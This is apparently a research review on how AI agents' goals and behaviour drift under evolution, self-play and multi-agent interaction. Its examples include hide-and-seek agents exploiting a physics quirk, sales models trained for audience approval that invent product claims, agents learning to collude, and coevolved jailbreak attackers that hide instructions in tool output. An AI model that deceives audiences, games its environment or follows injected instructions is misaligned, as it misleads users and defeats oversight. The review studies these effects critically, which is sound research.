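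In surviving populations, the reward coefficient for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04, while those for food and offspring stayed close to their starting values. The reward itself had changed, not just the way ents earned it. Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer neglected food for them.

However, survival was still possible under the fixed reward. An Ent that ignored most coins, lived longer and had more offspring could have earned more reward under the original coefficients. Bailey acknowledges this and explains that the Ents died out before discovering this behaviour. Changing the reward therefore made up for a failure of learning, and a better learner might not have needed the change.

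In the bottom row, where bodies and rewards could both change and coins increased quickly, all 12 populations collapsed. At the same speed, most populations survived when only rewards could change. Two kinds of adaptation that are each useful can therefore interfere with each other. In Bailey's example of evolved bodies for this combination, average maximum lifespan fell from 200 to 118 seconds and average maximum body mass almost halved.

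When coins gave Ents energy and made reproduction more likely, the coin coefficient rose to its maximum of 1 and all 12 populations survived. The food coefficient fell to 0.13 when the coins' benefit was strong and 0.04 when it was weak. These rewards were well adapted to current conditions, but a population that values food so little could struggle if coins stopped providing energy. When coins were mildly poisonous, the coin coefficient fell close to zero and 9 of 12 populations survived. When the poison was stronger, none of the 12 survived, but the supply of poisonous coins also rose faster, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the poison's strength.

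Dormant rewards could also become active. One population had never seen coins and had a reward coefficient of only 0.001 for them. When beneficial coins appeared, the coefficient rose to 1 in about 15,000 seconds, but it stayed near zero when the coins were useless.

The main pressure in these experiments came from Bailey, who controlled the coins, although the Ents also competed for food and mates. The results therefore show that goals can change as the environment changes, but they are weaker evidence about how agents change each other's goals.

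### Habitats: goals that compete with one another

*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) makes goals compete directly. The goals are short computer programs that calculate a reward, and each is paired with a policy trained to maximise that reward. One program might reward laying out three cards in ascending order, and another might reward making a simulated cheetah run backwards. Each new policy is trained from scratch on its own reward and then frozen, so only the rewards evolve.

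In each generation, the system tests every policy on every reward and records the scores in a cross-fitness matrix, where the entry in row i and column j is the score of policy i under reward j. A pair survives if it meets two conditions:

- No other policy scores higher on its reward than its own policy does.
- Its policy scores higher on that reward than random actions.

For example, suppose the population contains three card-playing pairs.

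| Policy trained for | Score for ascending order | Score for three of a kind | Score for ascending order with equal gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Three of a kind | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Ascending order with equal gaps | 9 | 1 | 7 |

The first pair dies out, and its reward disappears with it, because the policy trained for equal gaps is better at plain ascending order than the specialist. A goal can therefore vanish from the population even though its own policy pursues it well, because an agent with a different goal satisfies it better.

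The system then uses a language model in two roles to replace the losers. The Planner receives the surviving rewards, the matrix and summary measures of the population. It chooses how many offspring to create, picks up to three parents for each and describes the change to make. The Mutator turns each description into code, with up to four attempts to produce a program that runs.

Bolouri and colleagues calculate behavioural diversity, one summary measure, by rescaling each column so that its scores run from 0 to 1 and then taking the average cosine distance between rows. The distance is 0 for policies that do well on the same rewards in the same proportions, and 1 for policies with no successes in common. In the example, three of a kind is at distance 1 from both other policies, which are 0.17 apart, so diversity is about 0.72.

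The tests used a card table, a cart that balances a pole, a one-legged hopper and a simulated cheetah, with three random seeds for each. Final diversity averaged 0.38 for Habitats, compared with 0.22 when the Mutator changed surviving rewards without a Planner and 0.16 when the Mutator wrote each new reward without any parents as input.

This comparison warrants caution for several reasons. The Planner receives the diversity score and is instructed to explore more when it is low, so the system partly optimizes the measure used to judge it. Each method also produces its own rewards, so the scores come from different sets of tests. Results also varied a lot between seeds. With the same language model, average final diversity on the card table was 0.67 in the main experiment but only about 0.49 in a later comparison of models.

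A fairer test used ten card tasks that Bolouri and colleagues had chosen before evolution began. For each method, they trained a controller to switch between 15 of its frozen policies. After 10,000 practice games, controllers with Habitats policies won 62% of comparisons against policies trained from scratch for twice as long, counting ties as half a win. The figures were 53% without the Planner and 47% without parents. These results point the same way, but with ten tasks, the gap between 62% and 53% amounts to less than one task per seed.

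New goals can replace a population's existing ones within a single run. In one run, a policy trained on a reward called the Composite Arithmetic Solver, which combined multiplication with evenly spaced numbers, displaced specialists in four other rewards, including sorting cards and arranging them in consecutive order. Diversity shrank until later generations introduced rewards based on patterns such as prime numbers and matching outer cards. A second run had a similar takeover later on, while the third kept a broad mixture throughout.

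Habitats has a built-in mechanism for rewriting goals, so the experiment cannot show that goals would change without one. It does show that a goal's survival can depend on what other agents can do. However, each policy acts in its own copy of the environment and competes with the others only through the table of scores. A policy can eliminate another but can't block it, trick it or give it a reason to behave differently, as the duopolists do to each other.

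### How far the results generalise

Repeating a simulation can show which changes are predictable within it. Bailey let the Ents' bodies evolve ten times under constant conditions, without learning or changing rewards. Some inherited traits moved in the same direction in every run; for instance, Ents became larger and stored more energy. Other traits drifted up in some runs and down in others. After seeing a few runs, a forecaster could expect the consistent changes in the next one but would struggle to predict the direction of the others.

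Predictions may fail even when the simulation's rules stay the same. With learning, evolution and changing rewards all active, there were nine survivors out of 12 when coins were supplied more slowly and none when they were supplied faster. Body size also evolved in opposite directions under the constant conditions and in the example with a rising coin supply, though that example added learning and changing rewards.

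A single simulation can disprove a claim that something cannot happen. For example, anyone who argues that selection for survival must keep agents' goals favourable to survival has to account for shielding. Simulations can also identify the cause of a change, because researchers can switch off one process at a time, as Bailey did with learning, evolution and reward updating.

These simulations cannot show how common goal drift is elsewhere, because their designers choose how goals are stored, how often they change and how much a bad goal harms an agent. An Ent's goals are a few numbers that its mother's experience can adjust directly. In a trained neural network, a goal need not correspond to any particular number, and finding out how fast further training changes it requires experiments on trained models.

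## Training experiments: models that learn against one another

When neural networks train against one another, their interactions change their weights, while developers usually fix the reward rule in advance. Large changes in behaviour under a fixed reward rule are easy to observe, but it is much harder to tell whether a network's goals have also changed.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-known example comes from the AI company OpenAI. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

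Each game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 40%, the seekers could not move and nobody earned any reward. After that, hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 for straying too far outside the play area. They received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

Over hundreds of millions of games, six strategies appeared in turn:

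1. Seekers chased, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them to make a shelter.
3. After another 75 million, seekers learned to move ramps and jump over the shelter walls.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders began to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.
5. After about 380 million games in total, seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the shelter.
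6. Hiders learned to lock every box before they built their shelter.

This is an autocurriculum because a ramp is of little use until there is a shelter to jump into, and there is no reason to lock spare boxes until an agent can ride them.

Agents can ride a box because a quirk in the simulation lets them push themselves along even when they are not standing on the ground. An agent that stands on a box and grips it therefore carries the box with it. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. OpenAI says it did not know its environment supported some of these strategies, and that agents often exploit simulated worlds in ways the builders did not intend.

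The order of the strategies was fairly robust as long as the program varied the layout between games. With less variation, fewer stages appeared, and some hiders ran around using boxes as movable shields. Training with small batches of data never reached the fourth stage. Even the people who built the game could not foresee how far the sequence would go, but someone who had watched one run would have had a good idea of what to expect from another with the same settings.

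These changes in behaviour were hard to detect from the reward. Hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked.

All six strategies are examples of behavioural drift, since the agents' behaviour changed while the reward stayed the same. An agent whose only goal was to stay out of sight, or to keep its opponents in view, would have good reason to adopt each new strategy on its side.

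Baker and colleagues also trained agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely visited, to see what they would learn. The agents moved boxes a great deal when the reward depended only on the boxes' positions, but much less when it also took account of rotation and speed, or of everything an agent could observe. This suggests that opponents direct exploration, but the comparison changes the reward as well as removing the opponents. A cleaner test would keep the hide-and-seek reward and stop one team from learning. Seekers facing hiders frozen at the second stage could still learn to use ramps, but those hiders would not learn to lock the ramps away, so the seekers would have little reason to start riding boxes.

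### Wider games and safety training

DeepMind's XLand (2021) varied the game as well as the players. It generated many games in a 3D world and gave each agent its current goal as part of its input. An agent that hides in one game and seeks in the next is following the goal it was given, so this change isn't drift. One agent learned to play a wide range of these games, including some it had not seen in training. AdA, which began to run short of novelty after about a month, trained in a later version of this world.

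By 2026 much of this research had moved to language models. Zong and colleagues describe a large group of systems that use coevolution for safety. An attacker model writes jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around another model's safety training, and a defender model learns to refuse them. Training both together should prepare the defender for attacks that nobody has written yet. In one version, the attacker hides instructions in tool output that an agent reads.

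Problems known from simulated evolution also occur in these systems. An attacker can keep using the few types of attack that work, and a defender can forget how to handle old ones. One method makes attacks stop working once the attacker has found them, so that it must find new types. Another replays the defender's past failures. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had earlier used a league of opponents that included past versions of itself and "exploiters" trained to find its weaknesses.

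TriPlay-RL, one of the safety systems, also trains the model that judges whether answers are safe, so a rising safety score could mean that the defender has improved or that the judge has become more lenient. Distinguishing these explanations requires a judge from outside the training.

### One model sets problems and another solves them

Developers usually train language models to reason by using problems with known answers, which are expensive to collect. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no such problems. It trains two versions of the same language model, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger earns reward for posing problems near the limit of what the Solver can do, and the Solver earns reward for solving them.

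*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, gives a typical schedule. The Challenger trains for 5 steps, then the Solver for 10, and the cycle repeats. The Challenger's reward depends on the current Solver's eight answers to each problem. Whenever a new batch of problems arrives, the Solver's reward drops sharply.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a single model in both roles and a Python interpreter to check the answers. The model may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples. The interpreter runs every proposed program and rejects any that crash, use certain risky libraries or give different results on two runs.

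The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for writing the problem is

0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and otherwise 1 − s

Impossible and trivial problems therefore earn nothing. (Badly formatted responses also incur a penalty.) To see what this rewards, suppose the solver has a chance p of solving a problem and makes eight attempts. The average of 1 − s is 1 − p, but the reward is zero when all eight attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)⁸. The average reward is therefore

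(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The problem writer's reward is highest, at about 0.65, when the solver succeeds roughly 26% of the time. If the solver improves until it succeeds 60% of the time, the same problem earns only 0.40. Under the same formula, the writer now has to produce a harder problem to earn as much as before.

Both systems improved on standard tests that were not part of the training loop. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, gained 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning. A larger model from the same family gained 3.81 points in general reasoning after three rounds.

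In *Absolute Zero*, training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average over mathematics and coding tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The same average rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. The 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though the training used only code tasks. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from a method that used problems people had selected.

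These results show that the loop can produce improvement that extends beyond its own problems. They don't show how much of that improvement depends on training the problem-writer too. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) describes a loop that trains only the solver, although the current solver still determines which problems the fixed generator should aim for. Running this loop and R-Zero's from the same model, with the same amount of training, would help show what the Challenger's learning contributes.

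Several papers extend the idea. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the two models write and answer questions that require searching for information, and in *Agent0* they learn to use tools. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that evolves along with the other two.

### Harder problems and less reliable answers

*EvoVid* (2026) applies the method to questions about videos. It measures each version of the solver on 300 questions from each round, which is a useful form of the test against earlier generations.

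| Solver | Round 1 questions | Round 2 questions | Round 3 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.0% | 19.0% | 13.5% |
| After round 1 | 35.5% | 20.5% | 17.0% |
| After round 2 | 36.5% | 23.5% | 18.5% |
| After round 3 | 38.0% | 24.5% | 22.0% |

Every round of training improved the solver on all three sets of questions. But if we test each version only on the questions from its own round, the scores fall from 35.5% to 23.5% and then to 22.0%. From these scores alone, the solver would appear to be getting worse.

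The top row isolates the change in the questions, because the untrained solver stays the same. The questions may have become harder, as *EvoVid* concludes, but they may also have become more ambiguous. The reference answers come from another language model, GPT-5.4, which could be wrong more often on the later questions.

A more serious problem arises when there is no Python interpreter or other outside check to determine which answers are correct. A common solution is to let the solver answer each question several times and treat its most frequent answer as correct. Suppose a solver gives the right answer 60% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise. A vote over 11 attempts will then be right about 75% of the time. If the solver gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the vote will be right about 25% of the time, and training will make the mistake more common.

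Problems at the limit of the solver's ability are the ones on which its answers are most divided. A challenger that gets better at finding them also finds the problems on which the vote is least trustworthy. (The vote is more reliable if the wrong answers differ from one another.)

As expected, the self-generated labels, which serve as the correct answers in the solver's training, became less accurate over successive rounds. *VisPlay* (2025), which trains models on questions about images, estimates that label accuracy fell from 72% to 61%. Over the same rounds, the solver improved from 44% to 49% on the first-round questions. In *Learning What to Practice* (2026), label accuracy fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth, measured against human-verified answers.

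Harder questions account for only some of that fall. *Learning What to Practice* also describes a method that keeps a memory of why the solver makes mistakes. On the same fifth-round questions, a solver trained with this memory produced labels that were 72% accurate, and stricter filtering added another 3 points. The way the solver trained therefore changed label accuracy by up to 10 points.

The solver's test scores fell later and by much less. Without the memory, its mathematics average peaked at 69.5% in the third round and fell to 68.0% by the seventh. With the memory and filtering, the average peaked at 72.3% in the fifth round and then fell to 71.4%. Better labels therefore delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and other causes may be involved.

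Wrong labels also change what the solver is trained to do. Developers intend to reward correct answers, but the solver is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. The difference is modest when 83% of the labels are correct and large when only 65% are. The reward rule stays the same, but the answers it favours change with the solver's habits. In *Absolute Zero*, by contrast, the Python interpreter provides a fixed check, because a program produces the same output however much the model changes.

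### Training on an audience's approval

Many commercial uses of language models have nothing like the Python interpreter to check outputs, because success means that someone buys, votes or clicks. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models with public weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for this kind of success. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source.

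Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor known for a science-fiction series. Each character read two messages, commented on them and chose one.

El and Zou compared two training methods:

- In rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote two messages from the same source and then trained on the one that most of the audience preferred.
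- Text feedback added a second task, in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

The experiments used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and a different 1,024 for testing. Each trained model then competed against its untrained version, while GPT-4o checked both models' messages for harmful content.

The abstract reports three pairs of results: 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even 50% split, so 6.3% more sales means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests, while the increases in harm are relative to the untrained model's rate, which was often very low.

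The sales and election pairs also combine results from different models or methods. For sales, the 6.3% gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, and the 14.0% increase in harm comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the 4.9% gain comes from Llama with text feedback, and the 22.3% increase in harm comes from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. The results are less uniform when each gain is matched with the harm from the same trained model. In the table, harm means misrepresentation for sales and disinformation for the other two tasks.

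| Task | Model and method | Contests won | Harmful before | Harmful after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
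| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The sales result is fragile. The increase from 2.28% to 2.60% amounts to three or four pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o ran the check three times, and in two of those runs it flagged exactly 2.54% of pitches both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the third run.

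Qwen's social media result is much better supported. The number of posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to about 49, and all three checks gave very similar results. But Llama posted less disinformation on the same task, even though its posts also became more popular.

GPT-4o counted any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source as disinformation. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing. The untrained model's post gave no figure, the version trained with rejection fine-tuning gave 78, and the version trained with text feedback gave 80. A model that has learned to cite more figures will probably get more of them wrong, even if it has no tendency to deceive.

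A calculation supports this interpretation for Qwen. Suppose 1.66% of its posts contain an invented figure, and such posts always beat posts without one. The winner of a pair then has an invented figure whenever at least one of the two posts does, which happens 3.3% of the time. If training only made the model include invented figures as often as the winning posts do, the rate could not rise above 3.3%. It reached 4.0% with rejection fine-tuning and 4.8% with text feedback. Unless invented figures were more common in the training posts than in the test, the model must have learned something broader than it would from selection for invented figures alone.

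El and Zou repeated the experiments with characters defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again became more popular. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% on average and populist language in campaigns by 19.3%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Disinformation on social media rose by 77% for Qwen with text feedback but fell in the other three cases.

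The gain in popularity extended to real people, at least for sales, where 38 participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou calculate that this is very unlikely to be chance, but they treat all the comparisons as independent, although they came from only 49 pairs of pitches. The experiment also doesn't show whether people liked the misleading pitches in particular.

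### Competition or optimisation for approval?

El and Zou attribute the increase in harm to competition, but no rival adapted in their experiments. The same model wrote both messages in each training pair, and the opponent during testing was the untrained version of the model. Neither that opponent nor the audience learned. The study therefore doesn't meet the definition of coevolution that Zong and colleagues use, and simple optimisation for approval is enough to explain its results.

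The audience also read only the messages, not the source material, so it could not check them. In one case, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A character who preferred silicone would choose that pitch without learning that the description did not support the claim. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise false claims.

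Adding rivals and customers that learn could make the problem worse or better. An honest seller may lose sales to a rival that starts to exaggerate, until it exaggerates too. But a seller might do better with modest claims if customers learn to distrust exaggerated ones. Such reactions can matter a lot. In the duopoly, the aggressive firm profits only because its rival reacts.

An experiment could separate these effects by training three copies of one model on the same products for the same number of steps. The audience would rate the first copy's pitches without a rival. The second copy would compete against a frozen model, and the third against a model that was also learning. If deception rose equally in all three, competition would not be the cause. If it rose further only in the third, the rival's learning would be contributing to the rise. A fourth copy could pitch to customers who later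 find out whether its claims were true.

### New outputs or new goals?

These experiments, like the test of the isolated Qwen3-8B systems, measure outputs, so none of them establishes that a model acquired a new internal goal.

Baker and colleagues tested whether their agents' skills, but not their goals, carried over outside hide-and-seek. They replaced the last layer of the network and trained the agents on five new tasks with new rewards. Experience of hide-and-seek helped slightly with three of the tasks, but agents that started from scratch learned to build a shelter around a cylinder a little faster than the experienced agents did. The hiders had not learned a general ability to build shelters that they could easily use elsewhere.

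Researchers could test whether a hider's goal has changed by using a layout where it can step behind a wall at once but would be in full view while building a shelter. A hider that still built one might be following a habit, or it might value shelters for their own sake. Researchers would need further variations to tell which.

The same approach would work for the sales models. A researcher could tell them that customers have read the full product description and will reject any pitch that contradicts it. A model that pursues approval should then become more accurate. A model that kept inventing silicone cases would more likely have learned a style of writing that persists even when it loses sales. This test is especially relevant to text feedback, which trains a model to predict what an audience will think. That ability would help a model that pursues approval, but having it doesn't show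 that a model pursues approval.

The closest thing to direct evidence about goals comes from *Absolute Zero*. Zhao and colleagues report that the model they trained from Llama 3.1 8B occasionally wrote worrying chains of thought (the reasoning a model produces before its answer). They call this an "uh-oh moment" and recommend research on training that takes safety into account.

But a chain of thought is an output, and language models can write alarming text just because they have read a lot of it. To attribute such passages to self-play, researchers would have to compare how often the same model writes them before training, after self-play, and after an equal amount of training on problems that people chose. They should also check whether the model's actions change, because a model that writes about outwitting people but still sets ordinary programming problems is much less concerning than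 one that starts to tamper with the checks on its answers.

El and Zou call their results "emergent misalignment", a term that other researchers had used for a broader effect, in which models fine-tuned on narrow, unsafe data also became harmful in unrelated areas. El and Zou tested each model only on the kind of message it had trained to write. To find out whether the change extends to other kinds of writing, someone would have to give the sales model a task with no audience to please, such as summarising a contract, and see whether it still made things up.

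## Controlled experiments: language-model agents that learn from each other without retraining

A language model's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed, because its output also depends on the text in its prompt. If software adds each round's actions and rewards to the prompt, the model can repeat what worked before, whether for itself or for another agent. Researchers call this in-context learning. The loop has two steps:

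action = π(instructions, record so far)

new record = old record + everyone's actions and rewards

Here π is the model, and its weights stay fixed. Of the four adaptation channels, only memory and context change, so deleting the record restores the original behaviour. But a test with an empty record may reveal little about how the model behaves with a full one.

### The collusion game

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied self-evolving agents, which change their own weights, memory, tools or workflow from experience after deployment. In one of their games, eight agents decide at the same time whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grows by 20% if at least four agents collude and shrinks by 20% if fewer do. Agents that abstain keep what they have. After each round, every agent sees what all the others chose and the outcome.

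Let s be the chance that at least three of the other seven agents collude. An agent that joins them multiplies its capital on average by

1.2s + 0.8(1 − s) = 0.8 + 0.4s

which is more than 1 when s is above one half. If each of the others colludes independently with probability p, then

s = 1 − (1 − p)⁷ − 7p(1 − p)⁶ − 21p²(1 − p)⁵

and s reaches one half when p is about 0.36. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about its average payoff, should therefore collude once it expects each of the others to do so with a probability above about 36%.

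This creates a tipping point, a share of the population above which a behaviour spreads by itself and below which it dies out. If agents expect the others to collude as often as the group did in the last round, none should collude after a round with two colluders out of eight, but all should after a round with four.

Han and colleagues trained two versions of the small model Qwen3-8B to abstain:

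- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and adjusts the weights to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Here the preferred response was to abstain.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several responses to a prompt, scores them, and makes those that beat the group's average more likely. Here abstaining scored 1.0 and colluding 0.1.

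With a threshold of four, the initial collusion rate was 76.8% for the untrained model, 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. If agents choose independently at these rates, a group reaches the threshold in its first round 98%, 78% and 31% of the time.

The weights then stayed fixed for three rounds of play. The table compares the break-even probability at each threshold, calculated as above, with the general trend Han and colleagues describe.

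| Colluders needed | Break-even probability | Collusion over three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | Rose |
| 4 | 36% | Rose |
| 6 | 64% | Fell, often to near zero |
| 8 | 91% | Fell, often to near zero |

The trained models followed the same pattern. Training lowered the starting rate of collusion but did not stop it from spreading when collusion was easy. In one run with the GRPO model and a threshold of four, five agents colluded in the first round, then seven, then all eight. That start was unusual, because at a rate of 35.7% only about one group in nine would begin with five or more colluders.

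The size of the reward mattered less than the number of colluders required, but it could change the outcome in a borderline case. When six colluders were required, the untrained model's collusion rate rose only if success multiplied capital by 1.8. That reward lowers the break-even probability from 64% to 48%.

The sample may be very small. The three initial rates equal 43, 32 and 20 choices out of 56, and a single run of eight agents in each of the study's seven scenarios would produce 56 choices.

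The rules are also inconsistent. In the appendix and the example prompt, success multiplies every agent's capital by 1.2, even if the agent abstained. An agent's choice then affects whether success is possible only when exactly three others collude, and the break-even probability rises to about 46%.

### A habit that conflicts with the instructions

In the example prompt, each agent chooses whether to "invest" in a shared pool or "keep money", with the objective of maximising its final capital. The word "collusion" doesn't appear, and nobody outside the group loses anything. An agent that starts to invest after watching five others profit is following its instructions with better information. The experiment therefore shows that evidence in the prompt can override a trained habit, but not that the agents acquired a new goal. A stronger test would use collusion that hurts someone, such as fixing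 prices at customers' expense, and a model trained to refuse because of that harm.

Han and colleagues also found that a model can lose a habit without interacting with other agents. They trained Qwen3-4B to use Python code for mathematics, then gave it easy problems on which code used more resources and brought little benefit. Over five rounds, the GRPO version's use of code on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. To isolate the effect of other agents in the collusion game, researchers could show some groups a false record in which collusion had failed and show others no record.

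Training held up better in a third experiment, where eight agents bargained over a number such as a city's night-time noise limit. Some agents had the role of pushing the number up, and the others had the role of pushing it down. Over six rounds, agents without extra training increasingly made proposals that went against their roles, while those trained with DPO rarely did. One possible reason is that the training here reinforced the role in the prompt, whereas in the collusion game it opposed the instruction to maximise capital.

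### Conventions that nobody chose

In the collusion game, one choice can earn a higher reward than the other. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, removed that difference. They repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24 and asked each to pick a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its last five interactions, and its prompt did not mention a wider population.

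In Ashery and colleagues' experiments, populations of all four models tested settled on a single name, three of them within 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Agents were rewarded only for local matches, so the shared convention was a by-product.

Some names won more often than others. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two names, Q and M, and sampled thousands of first choices from agents with empty memories. Llama 3.1 70B agents chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from 50%. But by their third interaction, they chose M 56.3% of the time.

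The difference comes from how the model responds to failing to match. An agent that played M against Q, then Q against M, went back to M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. As M became more common, agents matched on it more often, which reinforced it.

Ashery and colleagues describe this as collective bias that can emerge without individual bias. Each agent's first choice was unbiased, but its response to its history was already asymmetric. Testing a single agent with many different histories could have revealed this.

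Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory of up to five interactions, 1,365 memories in all. They then simulated large populations from those probabilities without running the model again, and the simulations closely matched direct experiments.

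Across eleven word pairs and four models, interaction sometimes strengthened an initial preference, sometimes reversed one and sometimes created a new one. When agents chose between "her" and "his", populations converged on "her" for two of the models and on "his" for the other two, although individual agents had started with nearly identical preferences. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

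Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000. Chance matters less in a large population, as with genetic drift. But large Llama populations did not reliably settle on either word for two of the word pairs.

Flint and colleagues call these results "collective misalignment", by which they mean a mismatch between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values. The agents' objective, to score points by matching, never changed.

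### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how stable a convention was. They filled every agent's memory with one name and then introduced a committed minority of agents that always used the other name. They counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent interactions succeeded on the other name, normally within 30 rounds.

The critical share ranged from 2% (one committed agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the population had started with. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. A similar experiment with people found a tipping point of about 25%.

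No single percentage can therefore serve as a safety limit for groups of agents. A long-standing convention may be one that agents rarely deviate from, or one that nobody has yet challenged. The figures also depend on the time allowed, because a minority too small to succeed in 30 rounds might succeed in 300.

### Agreement in groups of up to 1,000

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), agents see everyone's opinion instead of one partner's. Each starts with one of two arbitrary opinions. The program picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of all the others' current opinions and asks it to choose again. The experiment involves no memory, reward or correct answer (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*).

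De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose the first option for each division of opinion. Let m be the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second. The results for nearly all the models fitted

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where β, the "majority force", measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If 60 of 100 agents favour the first option, m is 0.2. A model with β = 0.5 then chooses that option 55% of the time, so the majority shrinks. A model with β = 3.75 chooses it 82% of the time, so the majority grows.

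Near an even split, tanh(βm) is approximately βm, so a small lead grows only if β is above 1. Complete agreement requires a larger β, because even when everyone agrees, an agent still dissents with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)). In a group of N agents, the expected number of dissenters falls below one when β exceeds roughly (ln N)/2, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β also fell as the list grew longer. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement becomes impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size they tested. The evidence for the largest groups is weak because GPT-4 Turbo's coordination time at 1,000 agents comes from a single run. All these models are also now old.

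*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) offers another explanation for the limit, arguing that β falls because models have trouble turning a long list of opinions into a count, not because large groups are inherently hard to coordinate. De Marzo and colleagues had found that longer lists made little difference in simple counting tasks, but a model may count accurately when asked to and still misjudge the majority when choosing an opinion. If this explanation is right, agents shown a tally instead of a list should be able to agree in much larger groups.

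Larger groups therefore had more trouble agreeing in this study, whereas in the naming game they usually reached the same result more reliably. The findings are compatible because the agents had different information. In the naming game, an agent always reads about five interactions, regardless of group size.

Following the majority is harmless when the options are arbitrary, but not when one of them is wrong. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) mentions two follow-up preprints suggesting that the same tendency can lead models to adopt incorrect answers and unsafe values.

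### Predicting opinions from their starting point

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a compact model could forecast this kind of change in over 10,000 communities. Most had 32 agents, which either chose between two answers to a mathematics question or accepted or rejected a political statement. Each agent had its own persona or area of expertise and a network of friendly and unfriendly contacts. Over eight rounds, the agents stated an opinion, sent their contacts a short message with one reason, read the messages they received and reconsidered.

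Each opinion is +1 or −1. In the fitted model, the probability that an agent's next opinion is +1 is σ(h), where σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)) and

h = a × (sum of friends' opinions) + b × (sum of unfriendly contacts' opinions) + g

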